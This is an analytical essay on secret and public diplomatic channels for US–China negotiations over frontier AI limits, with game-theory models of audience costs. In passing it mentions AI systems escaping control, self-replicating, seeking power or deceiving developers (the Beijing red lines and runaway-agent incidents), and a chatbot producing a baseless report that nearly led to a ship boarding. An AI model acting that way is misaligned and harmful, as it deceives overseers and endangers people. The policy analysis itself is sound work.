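# Secret and public channels for negotiating limits on frontier AI between rival states

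## What exactly is secret in a secret negotiation?

In a secret negotiation, governments deliberately conceal from other people some part of the talks their representatives hold to settle disputes or set common rules. Governments have used secrecy in peace talks, in arms control and in approaches to enemies they officially refused to recognise. In the 2020s governments also began to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China are the leading builders of these models and also strategic rivals, so a limit that binds both would have to come from talks between them, whether those talks are public, closed to the press or secret.

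*Back Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2016), a review of the theory of secret talks, starts from the philosopher Sissela Bok's definition of keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information from someone. This definition implies that every secret has a content and an excluded person, but the phrase "secret negotiation" doesn't specify what is hidden or from whom. Talks can also be private without being secret. *Quiet and Secret Diplomacy*, a chapter on the practice, distinguishes ordinary discretion from a conscious wish to leave an activity unadvertised or to hide it from scrutiny.

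### Four things a government can hide

Berridge's *A Dictionary of Diplomacy* lists what secret diplomacy may conceal: the content of negotiations, the fact that they are going on, the content of any agreement, and the fact that an agreement exists. The last two can be grouped as the agreement's terms. Governments can also hide how they carry out an agreement. That makes four objects of secrecy: that talks are taking place, what the negotiators say, what terms they agree, and how governments carry out those terms.

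Hiding the existence of talks takes the most effort. Pruitt (2008) recounts in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* that when Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) negotiated near Oslo in 1993, the delegates travelled by roundabout routes and met in obscure places to avoid detection. *A Case for Clandestine Diplomacy*, a study of secret British and American talks with Libya, describes the essence of such contacts as deniability, meaning that the participants can claim they are not talking at all. Even this kind of secrecy has degrees. In the 1980s and 1990s Gerry Adams, leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Fein, exchanged messages with the British government through John Hume, a moderate nationalist politician, and then through Irish officials. The public knew about some of these conversations but, Pruitt points out, did not know that together they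 formed a chain through which Adams and London could communicate.

Concealing what negotiators say to each other is much more ordinary. Berridge calls the term "secret diplomacy" redundant in this sense, because serious negotiation is confidential anyway. When Jimmy Carter, Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat met at Camp David for thirteen days in September 1978, the public knew where they were, but reporters learned very little of what they discussed.

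Governments can keep their talks secret and still publish the result. The American president Woodrow Wilson meant to allow this when he called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" in January 1918, although the phrase was misread as a ban on private talks. Dominion's *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), a New Zealand newspaper report from that June, summarises a letter in which Wilson told the Senate that governments should negotiate without undue publicity and publish the completed treaty. A memorandum on Wilson's programme, reprinted in RealClearHistory's *An Academic Interpretation of Wilson's 14 Points* (2021), states the rule more exactly: confidential talks on delicate matters may go ahead, but nothing in them binds anyone unless it appears in the published text. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter later adopted part of this idea. It requires member states to register their treaties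 with the UN, which publishes them, and a party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before a UN body.

The terms of an agreement can also be partly secret. The Israeli scholar Aharon Klieman, whose work Wanis-St. John reviews, found that secret talks end in public agreements, public agreements with secret side-agreements, or agreements whose existence stays hidden. The German–Soviet pact of August 1939 had a published text promising non-aggression and a secret protocol dividing eastern Europe. In 1928, the British and French foreign ministers openly alluded to an agreement they had made but kept its text secret, which Time magazine called "Secropen Diplomacy".

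Secrecy about how the parties carry out an agreement receives less attention, though it may matter most for a technical subject. A government can publish a promise but keep confidential the inspection results, the staffing of a hotline or the complaints each side makes about the other. In September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements had not established who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It is hard to tell from outside whether the two governments have settled these details privately or have not settled them at all.

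Each of the four objects can be open or hidden, which gives sixteen combinations. Some make no sense. A government cannot, for example, publish a record of talks and also deny that they took place. Most of the others are possible, and governments move between them as a negotiation goes on. Israel and the PLO hid the Oslo talks from January to August 1993, then publicly signed the resulting declaration at the White House. They met in secret again to work out the first Israeli withdrawal, from Gaza and Jericho, which the army completed openly in May 1994. Oslo was therefore secret at some stages and public at others, and the same will be true of most negotiations over AI.

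### Hidden from whom

A negotiation can be kept secret from anyone except the rival taking part in it, and leaders often try harder to exclude their own colleagues than foreign governments. As President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger ran a private line to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in parallel with the State Department's negotiations. Wanis-St. John (2006) notes in *Back-Channel Negotiation* that Kissinger also kept the secretary of state uninformed about initiatives towards China, Russia and the Middle East. In South Africa, President P. W. Botha authorised secret contacts with the imprisoned Nelson Mandela and at first demanded that other cabinet members not know of them.

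Keeping talks secret from the people who must carry out a deal can make them less willing to compromise later. Israel's leaders left the army out of the Oslo talks, but it joined the next round, on Gaza and Jericho. A Palestinian negotiator told Wanis-St. John in an interview that the army's representatives took harder positions in that round because it had been excluded from Oslo. In a deal on frontier AI, private companies would also have to carry out the terms. They build most of the leading models, so a government that accepted a limit on training would need them to obey it, and would have to tell at least some of their staff what it had promised.

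Legislatures are harder to bypass, at least for some kinds of agreement. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. *Diplomacy, Secret*, an encyclopedia entry on the American record, links this rule to a general bias towards openness that has never ruled out secret diplomacy. A president who wants to keep terms from the Senate has to choose a form of agreement that does not need its vote.

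Negotiations can also be kept secret from allies and mediators. While Russia and the United States were leading international mediation between Armenia and Azerbaijan, Armenia's top national security official travelled to the Azerbaijani capital and arranged a ceasefire directly. In 1928, by contrast, the British and French ministers withheld their text from the public but sent a summary to the American secretary of state, who was not free to release it.

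### The channels

Diplomats and scholars sort negotiations by channel, meaning who is talking and who knows about it. A *front channel* consists of official talks whose existence is publicly known. The talks between Israel and Palestinian representatives that opened in Madrid in 1991 and continued in Washington are a standard example. Most front-channel meetings are *acknowledged but closed*, meaning the public knows they are happening but has to rely on leaks and on the readout, the account that a government publishes afterwards. Camp David was acknowledged but closed, and so was the first US–China dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed in a single sentence in September 2026 that the dialogue had taken place.

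A *back-channel* is also official, but its existence is hidden from the public and often from most of the government. The standard example is Oslo, which ran at the same time as the Washington talks. Wanis-St. John compares back-channels to black markets because the same parties may bargain over the same issues outside the approved talks. Back-channel negotiators tend to be closer to the top leader than ordinary diplomats are, which lets them explore more options and commit themselves more readily.

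*Track II* refers to meetings of scientists, former officials or company staff who cannot commit their governments. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. A private Track II meeting of well-connected people can look much like a back-channel, but the participants have no mandate from their governments. The Oslo talks show how easily one can become the other. Two university professors represented the Israeli side in the first five of the twelve rounds, and government officials took over for the last seven. Pruitt counts even the early rounds as back-channel communication because the professors were in close touch with members of the government.

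A *secret agreement* is one whose existence or terms stay hidden after the parties have made it. In the Reinsurance Treaty of 1887, for example, Germany and Russia secretly promised each other neutrality in certain wars. People often confuse secret agreements, which are a result of negotiation, with back-channels, which are a means of negotiating. But arguments against secret treaties do not automatically count against secret talks. Oslo was a back-channel that produced a public agreement, so Wilson's rule would have allowed it while forbidding the treaty of 1887.

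### What a limit on frontier AI could be

Two governments could promise to limit how frontier AI is trained, released or used. Limits on training might cap the computing power that a developer may use to build a single model, or require a pause before a developer starts on a much stronger one. Limits on release might require safety tests before a model reaches the public, or forbid developers to publish the weights of the most dangerous models (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can copy and run it). Limits on use might forbid letting any AI system decide on a nuclear launch, or using models to help make a biological weapon.

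Other promises require each side to share information but don't limit what it builds. Under a duty of capability disclosure, each government would tell the other what its models can do, or how it measured this. Under a duty to warn, each would report serious incidents, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control and is attacking computer networks. The US–China AI dialogue has so far dealt mostly with promises of this kind. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods and create an alert channel, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) described the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow development.

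### Why rivals want limits and distrust them

Each government has reasons to want the other to hold back, and some reasons to hold back itself. A model that helps a terrorist group build a weapon is a danger to both countries, whichever trained it, and a military system that misreads a crisis could start a war that neither wants. But a government that restrains its developers while its rival quietly carries on may lose the lead and the military and economic power that comes with it. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that at the September 2026 meeting where President Trump agreed to the alert channel with Xi Jinping, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

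Theorists of international relations often model cooperation between states with common interests as a prisoner's dilemma. In that tradition, according to Wanis-St. John, the main obstacle to cooperation is the fear that the other side will defect. Suppose each government values racing ahead alone at 3, mutual restraint at 2, a mutual race at 1 and being the only one to hold back at 0. Whatever the rival does, racing is worth one point more than restraint. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 2 each.

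Repetition can change the result. If both states expect to face the same choice again and again, and either would respond to cheating by racing from then on, restraint is the better choice as long as each round is worth at least half as much to them as the one before. This assumes that the victim notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds, each round must be worth at least about 84% as much as the one before. Verification, the means by which each side checks on the other, can therefore partly replace trust. Repetition also helps less if a government believes that a short lead in AI would settle the contest for good, since there would be no later round in which to punish cheating.

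How well the model fits depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If they think an unrestrained system would endanger its own builder, they may value winning the race alone at perhaps 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than they value mutual restraint. Each side then does best to show restraint if the other does, but may still doubt what the other believes and intends. Talks can reduce that doubt, but they also reveal other information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued AI safety talks partly for the insight they give into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably make the same calculation about the United States, so both sides have reason to be guarded.

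### Reaching an agreement and keeping it

The channel that makes agreement more likely may well not be the one that makes an agreement last. Secrecy can keep a negotiation away from spoilers, the people or groups that want to prevent or undo a deal. A public promise can be harder to break, because a leader who breaks one may be punished politically at home, which is known as an audience cost. Bjola (2014) argues in *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem* that secret talks protect negotiators from grandstanding and let them save face, but that agreements concluded under public scrutiny are more legitimate and much more likely to be implemented successfully. Negotiators who work in secret may also overestimate what they can carry out once their opponents at home find out.

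Not everyone accepts that secrecy is useful, even at the start. In *History Shows Us That Open Diplomacy Is Best*, Clemens (2011) argues that Wilson's call for open covenants, openly arrived at, is still the better guide to foreign policy. Pruitt is more favourable to back-channels but warns that relying on them heavily can produce flimsy agreements, which rest on too narrow a base or leave out major issues. Pruitt proposes spending enough time to build a broad coalition behind the deal, which usually means letting more people in on the secret.

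## Through which channels have the United States and China discussed AI?

Since 2023, Americans and Chinese have discussed the risks of frontier AI both unofficially and officially. The public did not know about some of the unofficial meetings. The two governments have mostly acknowledged the official talks but held them in private, publishing only a few lines afterwards. Officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. A new series began after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, which led to the US–China AI dialogue.

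### Unofficial meetings

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of two leading American AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and of the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings. Nobody announced them, but according to the newspaper the White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about them.

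These were Track II meetings, not a back-channel, but the participants probably had a reason to keep them secret. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, so an American company that openly discussed its technology with state-backed Chinese experts risked a political backlash at home.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, are more open. Participants talk in private, then publish a signed statement. They have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At the first meeting, held at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the scientists asked governments to track AI incidents and make developers register models above a certain level of capability. In Beijing in March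 2024 they proposed five "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, act to increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its abilities. Statements from Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025 added proposals on preparing for emergencies and on verification.

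Meetings like these can help both sides agree on definitions. Two governments can't promise to warn each other about a model that has escaped control until they agree on what counts as losing control. A scientist can propose a definition and later withdraw it without political consequences, while a diplomat who proposes one may seem to be making a concession. Track II participants can also draft ideas that officials later take up, or test a proposal that a government wants discussed but isn't ready to endorse.

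Officials had still not finished the work on definitions in the autumn of 2026. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the November talks might cover. Its author had spoken to core participants in US–China Track II talks. The first task the article listed for officials was to decide which situations count as major risks and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. Scientists had offered part of an answer in Beijing two and a half years earlier.

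It is hard to trace how much of this reaches governments. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noticed that speakers at the UN Security Council, including Bengio, had used almost the same words a day earlier. But the Chinese government had already used the phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the same month as the Ditchley meeting, so Beijing may have taken from the scientists only confirmation that its own wording was acceptable abroad.

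Track II participants cannot commit a state. The people who signed the Beijing red lines had no power to stop a training run in either country, and neither government had to reply. Company staff have a little more power because they can take ideas back to the firms that build the models. But OpenAI cannot promise what the American government will allow, and its employees cannot bind its competitors. A joint statement can also make agreement look wider than it is, because people who think the risks are exaggerated are less likely to attend the talks.

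### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, discussed preparations for the talks in Bangkok the following January. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side, which also included officials from technology and planning ministries.

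Both governments announced the meeting beforehand, and American officials warned reporters not to expect a joint statement. Each side published its own account afterward. The White House called the exchange candid and constructive and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese government said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The public therefore learned each side's complaints, but little about what the two had told each other about their models or safety methods.

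The two governments announced no second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025. Their leaders met in Peru in November 2024 and publicly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### From Beijing to New York

During Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) noted that this was the first visit by an American president in nine years and thought the meeting had helped to put AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, described the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain.

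Four months passed before the officials met. The preparations became public through unnamed sources. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides planned to meet before Xi's September visit to Washington but had not set dates.

The meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one, which included the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The body of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI only in its last sentence, which added nothing to the headline. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, described eight hours of closed-door talks at JPMorgan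 Chase's headquarters but did not establish how much of that time went to AI.

Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. It was the first under Trump and the first under the trade consultations.

Most of what the public learned about the agenda came from Bessent. He called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The next day he announced that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that they would discuss a hotline and look for common ground on major risks such as runaway agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own and escape control. Later, people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told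 Yuyuan Tantian that time in New York had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. If that is right, the officials had settled little, which would explain the thin result without assuming that they were hiding detailed terms.

The change of personnel since Geneva may matter more than anything in the readouts. Security officials and diplomats ran the 2024 talks, but in 2026 the job went to the two men in charge of the trade negotiations, both senior enough to deal with their leaders directly. That makes it easier to decide quickly or to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs. It also means that a trade quarrel could stop the AI talks, and that the negotiators are not specialists in how models behave. The two sides did try to keep one dispute separate. According to Huxiu, Greer made clear that American controls on chip exports were not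 on the agenda, although Roytburg described looser controls as one of Xi's main requests that week.

Huxiu also suggested that an incident CNN reported on 18 September may explain why the governments wanted a warning channel. According to CNN, during the American conflict with Iran that spring, an intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the operation called off. The New York meeting took place two days after CNN's story, and Huxiu's commentary treats the timing as significant.

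The dates are weak evidence of a link between the incident and the talks. Trump and Xi had agreed on talks in May, and by July Reuters knew the talks were planned for September. The incident may still have made American officials keener on a warning channel, since they could have known about it months before the press did. Neither government has linked the incident to the talks. The Pentagon declined to comment on the story, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about it.

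### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday night, and the Chinese government published its own account on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the passages on AI from both, which differ in a few words.

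| | White House | Chinese government (official English text) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" it |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
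| The warning channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The rest of the wording is almost identical. Both texts give the purpose as "to exchange views", call the follow-up the "next exchange", and describe a "bilateral communication channel". Two press offices working separately would be unlikely to choose the same phrases in the same order, so the negotiators had probably agreed on a common text, which each government then adjusted for its own public.

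The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese text does not use the term. Perhaps Xi accepted only that the Americans would call the dialogue what they liked. The term could cause trouble later, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, a warning channel for "SI incidents" would cover almost nothing that has happened so far. The administration plainly means AI in general, but a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could point to the narrower sense.

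The wordings "established" and "agreed on the establishment" differ on whether the dialogue already existed. A similar discrepancy arose over the Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts that Trump and Xi had agreed on in May. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the White House announced that the board had gone into operation in the week of the state visit. The Chinese commerce ministry later gave 13 November as the date of its inaugural meeting. So a body that the White House says exists may not yet have met in any form that Beijing recognises.

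An October meeting would have satisfied a commitment to meet "by November", but not one to meet "in November". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) made the commitment sound even more formal by describing a "next round" in November, while both government texts mention only an "exchange". A round suggests delegations and an agenda, whereas two presidents talking about AI for five minutes could count as an exchange. This ambiguity became important in Shenzhen.

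Neither text names the officials who would lead the dialogue, the questions they would take up or the events that would trigger a warning. The Associated Press described the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". It did include a promise of a memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communications. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the agency that this emphasis on working-level contact looked like an effort to make stability more durable. That is a fair point about the package as a whole, but working-level contact on AI had not yet appeared in public.

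### Trump's refusal and Bessent's proposal

Trump publicly rejected controls on AI in the same week that his Treasury secretary, Bessent, proposed a warning system to China. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent suggested to He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. On Tuesday, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On Thursday morning, before meeting Xi, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post, in which Trump added that this was China's position too. In another line, quoted by Roytburg, he named the justice department as America's guardrail. By Friday night, the White House had announced the dialogue and the warning channel.

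Roytburg took this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy did not fully match. The two did differ, but the diplomacy was fairly public. Bessent described his proposal to reporters, and the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed the talks at a press conference on the day of Trump's post. Both positions were public by Thursday evening. Only the negotiation and whatever He Lifeng said in reply stayed private.

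The two positions may never have conflicted, since a duty to warn does not limit what American companies may build. Trump may also have wanted to avoid the political damage of seeming to yield to a rival. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that he had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, which would have made an announced limit awkward to defend. Bessent could possibly have taken a position that Trump did not yet share, but this seems the least likely explanation because Trump himself agreed to the alert system when he met Xi, and the White House then listed it among the visit's achievements. No public evidence shows whether Trump was being consistent or protecting himself politically, and he may have been doing some of both.

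Trump's claim about China's position was partly right. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "fearmongering" meant to keep America ahead. But Xi sounded quite different when he stood next to Trump a few hours after the post. In the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urges safeguards while Trump resists curbs. Xi also told Trump that they could continue their dialogue and jointly guard against malicious use of AI. Like Trump, he had an audience in mind. China had launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries in July, and the contrast with Trump helped Beijing present itself as the responsible power. Xi gave up little by sounding more cooperative, since he offered no specific limit on Chinese developers in these remarks.

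### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Bessent raised expectations in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to "advance" the new dialogue, which he presented as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. His reported remarks did not include a date for a separate session or the names of the officials who would attend. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the AI talks as due.

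Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a session of the dialogue or the warning channel.

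On the day the leaders met, the Chinese commerce ministry disclosed that officials had held the Board of Trade's first meeting by video six days earlier and would soon convene a working group on agriculture. Ng reported no equivalent announcement for AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told her that the two governments might prefer to build trust by first showing results on something easier than AI, such as farm trade.

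Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November and did not mention that it had taken place. Abiri proposed that the two countries go beyond the warning channel, which is useful only after something has gone wrong, and discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

No public report up to 5 December 2026 shows that the dialogue held a separate session in November. The two governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Their September wording allows this, and it fits Bessent's remark that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Alternatively, officials may have postponed the round, or met on the edge of the summit or later in the month without announcing it. The ministry waited six days to disclose the trade meeting, so a late announcement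 would not be strange, but an ordinary delay becomes a less likely explanation as time passes. If the leaders' meeting was the whole November round, AI shared an hour with trade, Taiwan, drugs, fraud and Iran, which is too little time to compare testing methods or write rules for a hotline.

American accounts of Shenzhen described more agreement than the Chinese one, and they came largely from television interviews. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted a Fox News interview in which Trump talked about super intelligence, among other subjects. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported that Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least "minimum guardrails", though they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. On the same day he repeated his opposition to strong regulation. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi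 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent listed an understanding on human involvement in military decisions among the trip's main achievements.

Xinhua's readout mentions neither the guardrails nor the military understanding, although Xi's general line about human control is compatible with both. The public evidence for the November results is therefore weaker than for the September results, which both governments confirmed by publishing nearly the same sentences. In November only one side described an agreement, while the other published a general hope. Trump's public position had at least moved from wanting to leave AI exactly where it was to accepting some undefined minimum, but it isn't clear that Xi would describe their conversation the same way.

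Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. AI will again compete with other issues for their time. AsiaOne reported that the leaders would probably have to settle the tariff cuts there, as well as the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

### Is there a back-channel?

The official talks have been about as secretive as ordinary diplomacy. The governments acknowledged the talks, sometimes in advance, but kept what was said private. They published an outline of the September outcome and have told the public almost nothing about how they are carrying it out. Chinese negotiators remarked on the shortage of time, which suggests that the New York readouts were thin because there was little to report. Nothing comparable has come out about Shenzhen.

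It is not known whether a true back-channel on AI exists alongside these talks. The press has not reported one, but a successful back-channel stays out of the press while it is in use. The Oslo talks stayed hidden for about eight months. A newspaper reported the undisclosed Geneva meetings only half a year after the first one, even though the participants were private citizens with less to hide. American and Chinese officials have also met without notice in recent years. Sullivan and Wang Yi met for two days in Vienna in May 2023, and their governments announced it only afterwards.

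The lack of reports about a back-channel on AI is only weak evidence that none exists if reporters were unlikely to discover one. As a rough illustration, suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that a back-channel existed, and that reporters would have had a 20% chance of discovering it by now. Hearing nothing should lower the 30% estimate only to about 26%. If reporters would have had an 80% chance of discovering it, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

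The chance that a back-channel has stayed secret depends on how many people would know about it. Information often leaks from Washington. Unnamed sources told Reuters about the September talks two months early, and four sources told CNN about the cargo ship. A back-channel involving several departments would probably have leaked too, but one limited to two trusted envoys and their leaders could well have stayed hidden. There may also be less need for one than in earlier negotiations, since Bessent and He Lifeng already have the access to their leaders that usually makes a back-channel attractive, and they can talk for hours without publishing more than a sentence.

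## Does a domestic audience help or hinder a negotiator?

Bessent and He Lifeng could make offers in New York without anyone at home hearing them. That privacy matters only if a domestic audience changes what negotiators say or what their governments do afterwards. An audience can strengthen a negotiator, because a rival has more reason to believe a leader who would be embarrassed to back down. It can also hinder a negotiator, because a compromise that serves a country well may still look like surrender. Since the 1990s, political scientists have built formal models of both effects and tested parts of them in surveys and archives. Most of this work concerns threats of war, so some of it applies poorly to promises to limit AI.

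### Two prices a leader can pay

Audience costs are the punishment a leader faces at home for breaking a public promise or backing down from a public threat. A *concession cost* is the political damage a leader suffers at home for being seen to yield to a rival. A leader can incur one without the other. A president who accepts a Chinese proposal to cap the computing power used in training may incur a concession cost as soon as the news comes out, without having broken any promise. A president who announces the cap and then lets American companies exceed it may incur an audience cost, although ignoring the cap concedes nothing to China.

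Secrecy reduces both prices. A hidden limit is cheaper to accept than a public one, but it is also cheaper to break.

### Why going public can make a threat believable

The modern debate began with *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side hopes the other will quit first. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on.

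Suppose a government would lose 3 by giving up the disputed issue and 5 by fighting. A private threat to fight is then a bluff, and a rival who knows the numbers will ignore it. If the leader makes the threat in public, and retreating would now mean losing another 4 at home, the total loss from backing down is 7. Fighting is now the smaller loss, so the rival should take the threat seriously. The public threat is also evidence that the leader is willing to fight. A leader who would lose 10 by fighting would still back down and lose 7, and therefore has good reason not to threaten in public.

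In Fearon's model, differences in military strength that everyone can observe have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both governments took them into account before entering it. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies. But both leaders may commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, and then both prefer war to retreat.

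This account treats the disputed thing as indivisible. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, let the two sides divide it, and public commitments then stopped working as useful signals. In their model, a satisfied state makes an offer to a dissatisfied one without knowing the dissatisfied state's willingness to fight. Suppose a territory is worth 1 and each side would win a war half the time. Whoever wins, the satisfied state would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, while a determined opponent would lose 0.1 and a hesitant one 0.3. A determined opponent then accepts no less than 0.4, a hesitant one accepts as little as 0.2, and the satisfied state would rather fight than give up more than 0.6.

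A determined leader might try to prove their resolve by making a high public demand. But if the satisfied state would meet the demand, a hesitant leader has every reason to make it too. A hesitant leader would avoid only demands above 0.6, and the satisfied state would rather fight than concede that much. A demand high enough to be believed therefore leads to the war it was supposed to prevent.

Moderate public demands can still preserve peace in this model, because they put pressure on the satisfied state, not because they reveal which kind of leader it faces. If both kinds of leader commit themselves to 0.3, the hesitant one can no longer accept 0.2, so the satisfied state saves less by making a low offer. With these numbers, it makes the safe offer of 0.4 whenever it thinks the chance of facing a determined opponent is above a third, down from a half without the commitments.

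Only some AI limits are divisible in this sense. Governments can set a cap on computing power at any level, so public demands about the cap would probably work mainly as pressure. A rule that no AI system may decide on a nuclear launch has no obvious halfway point, so it is closer to the kind of issue Fearon had in mind.

Public demands can also trap both sides, as Leventoğlu and Tarar showed in an earlier article, *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). Suppose two negotiators are dividing 10 points. If one tells voters to expect 7, and they would punish him severely for bringing home less, the other may settle for 3. If both promise 7, either at least one must break his promise or they must go home without a deal. When both would be punished about equally for breaking their word, each does better by making a high public demand whatever the other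 does, but both end up worse off than if neither had made one. This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the AI race. Leventoğlu and Tarar see avoiding it as a reason to negotiate in secret.

### Why a private threat can be enough

The leader who receives a threat also has a domestic audience. Kurizaki (2007) modeled this in *Efficient Secrecy* and found that a private threat can be as effective as a public one, even though the receiver has less reason to believe it.

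For example, suppose the receiver loses 3 by conceding the issue and 8 by going to war. If the threat is public, humiliation raises the loss from conceding to 7, so a receiver that fully believes the threat will narrowly prefer to concede. If the threat is private, the receiver loses only 3 by conceding, so it should give way as long as it thinks the chance of war is above three in eight. If public humiliation adds 6 instead of 4, the receiver loses 9 by conceding in public, so it fights, although it would have given way in private.

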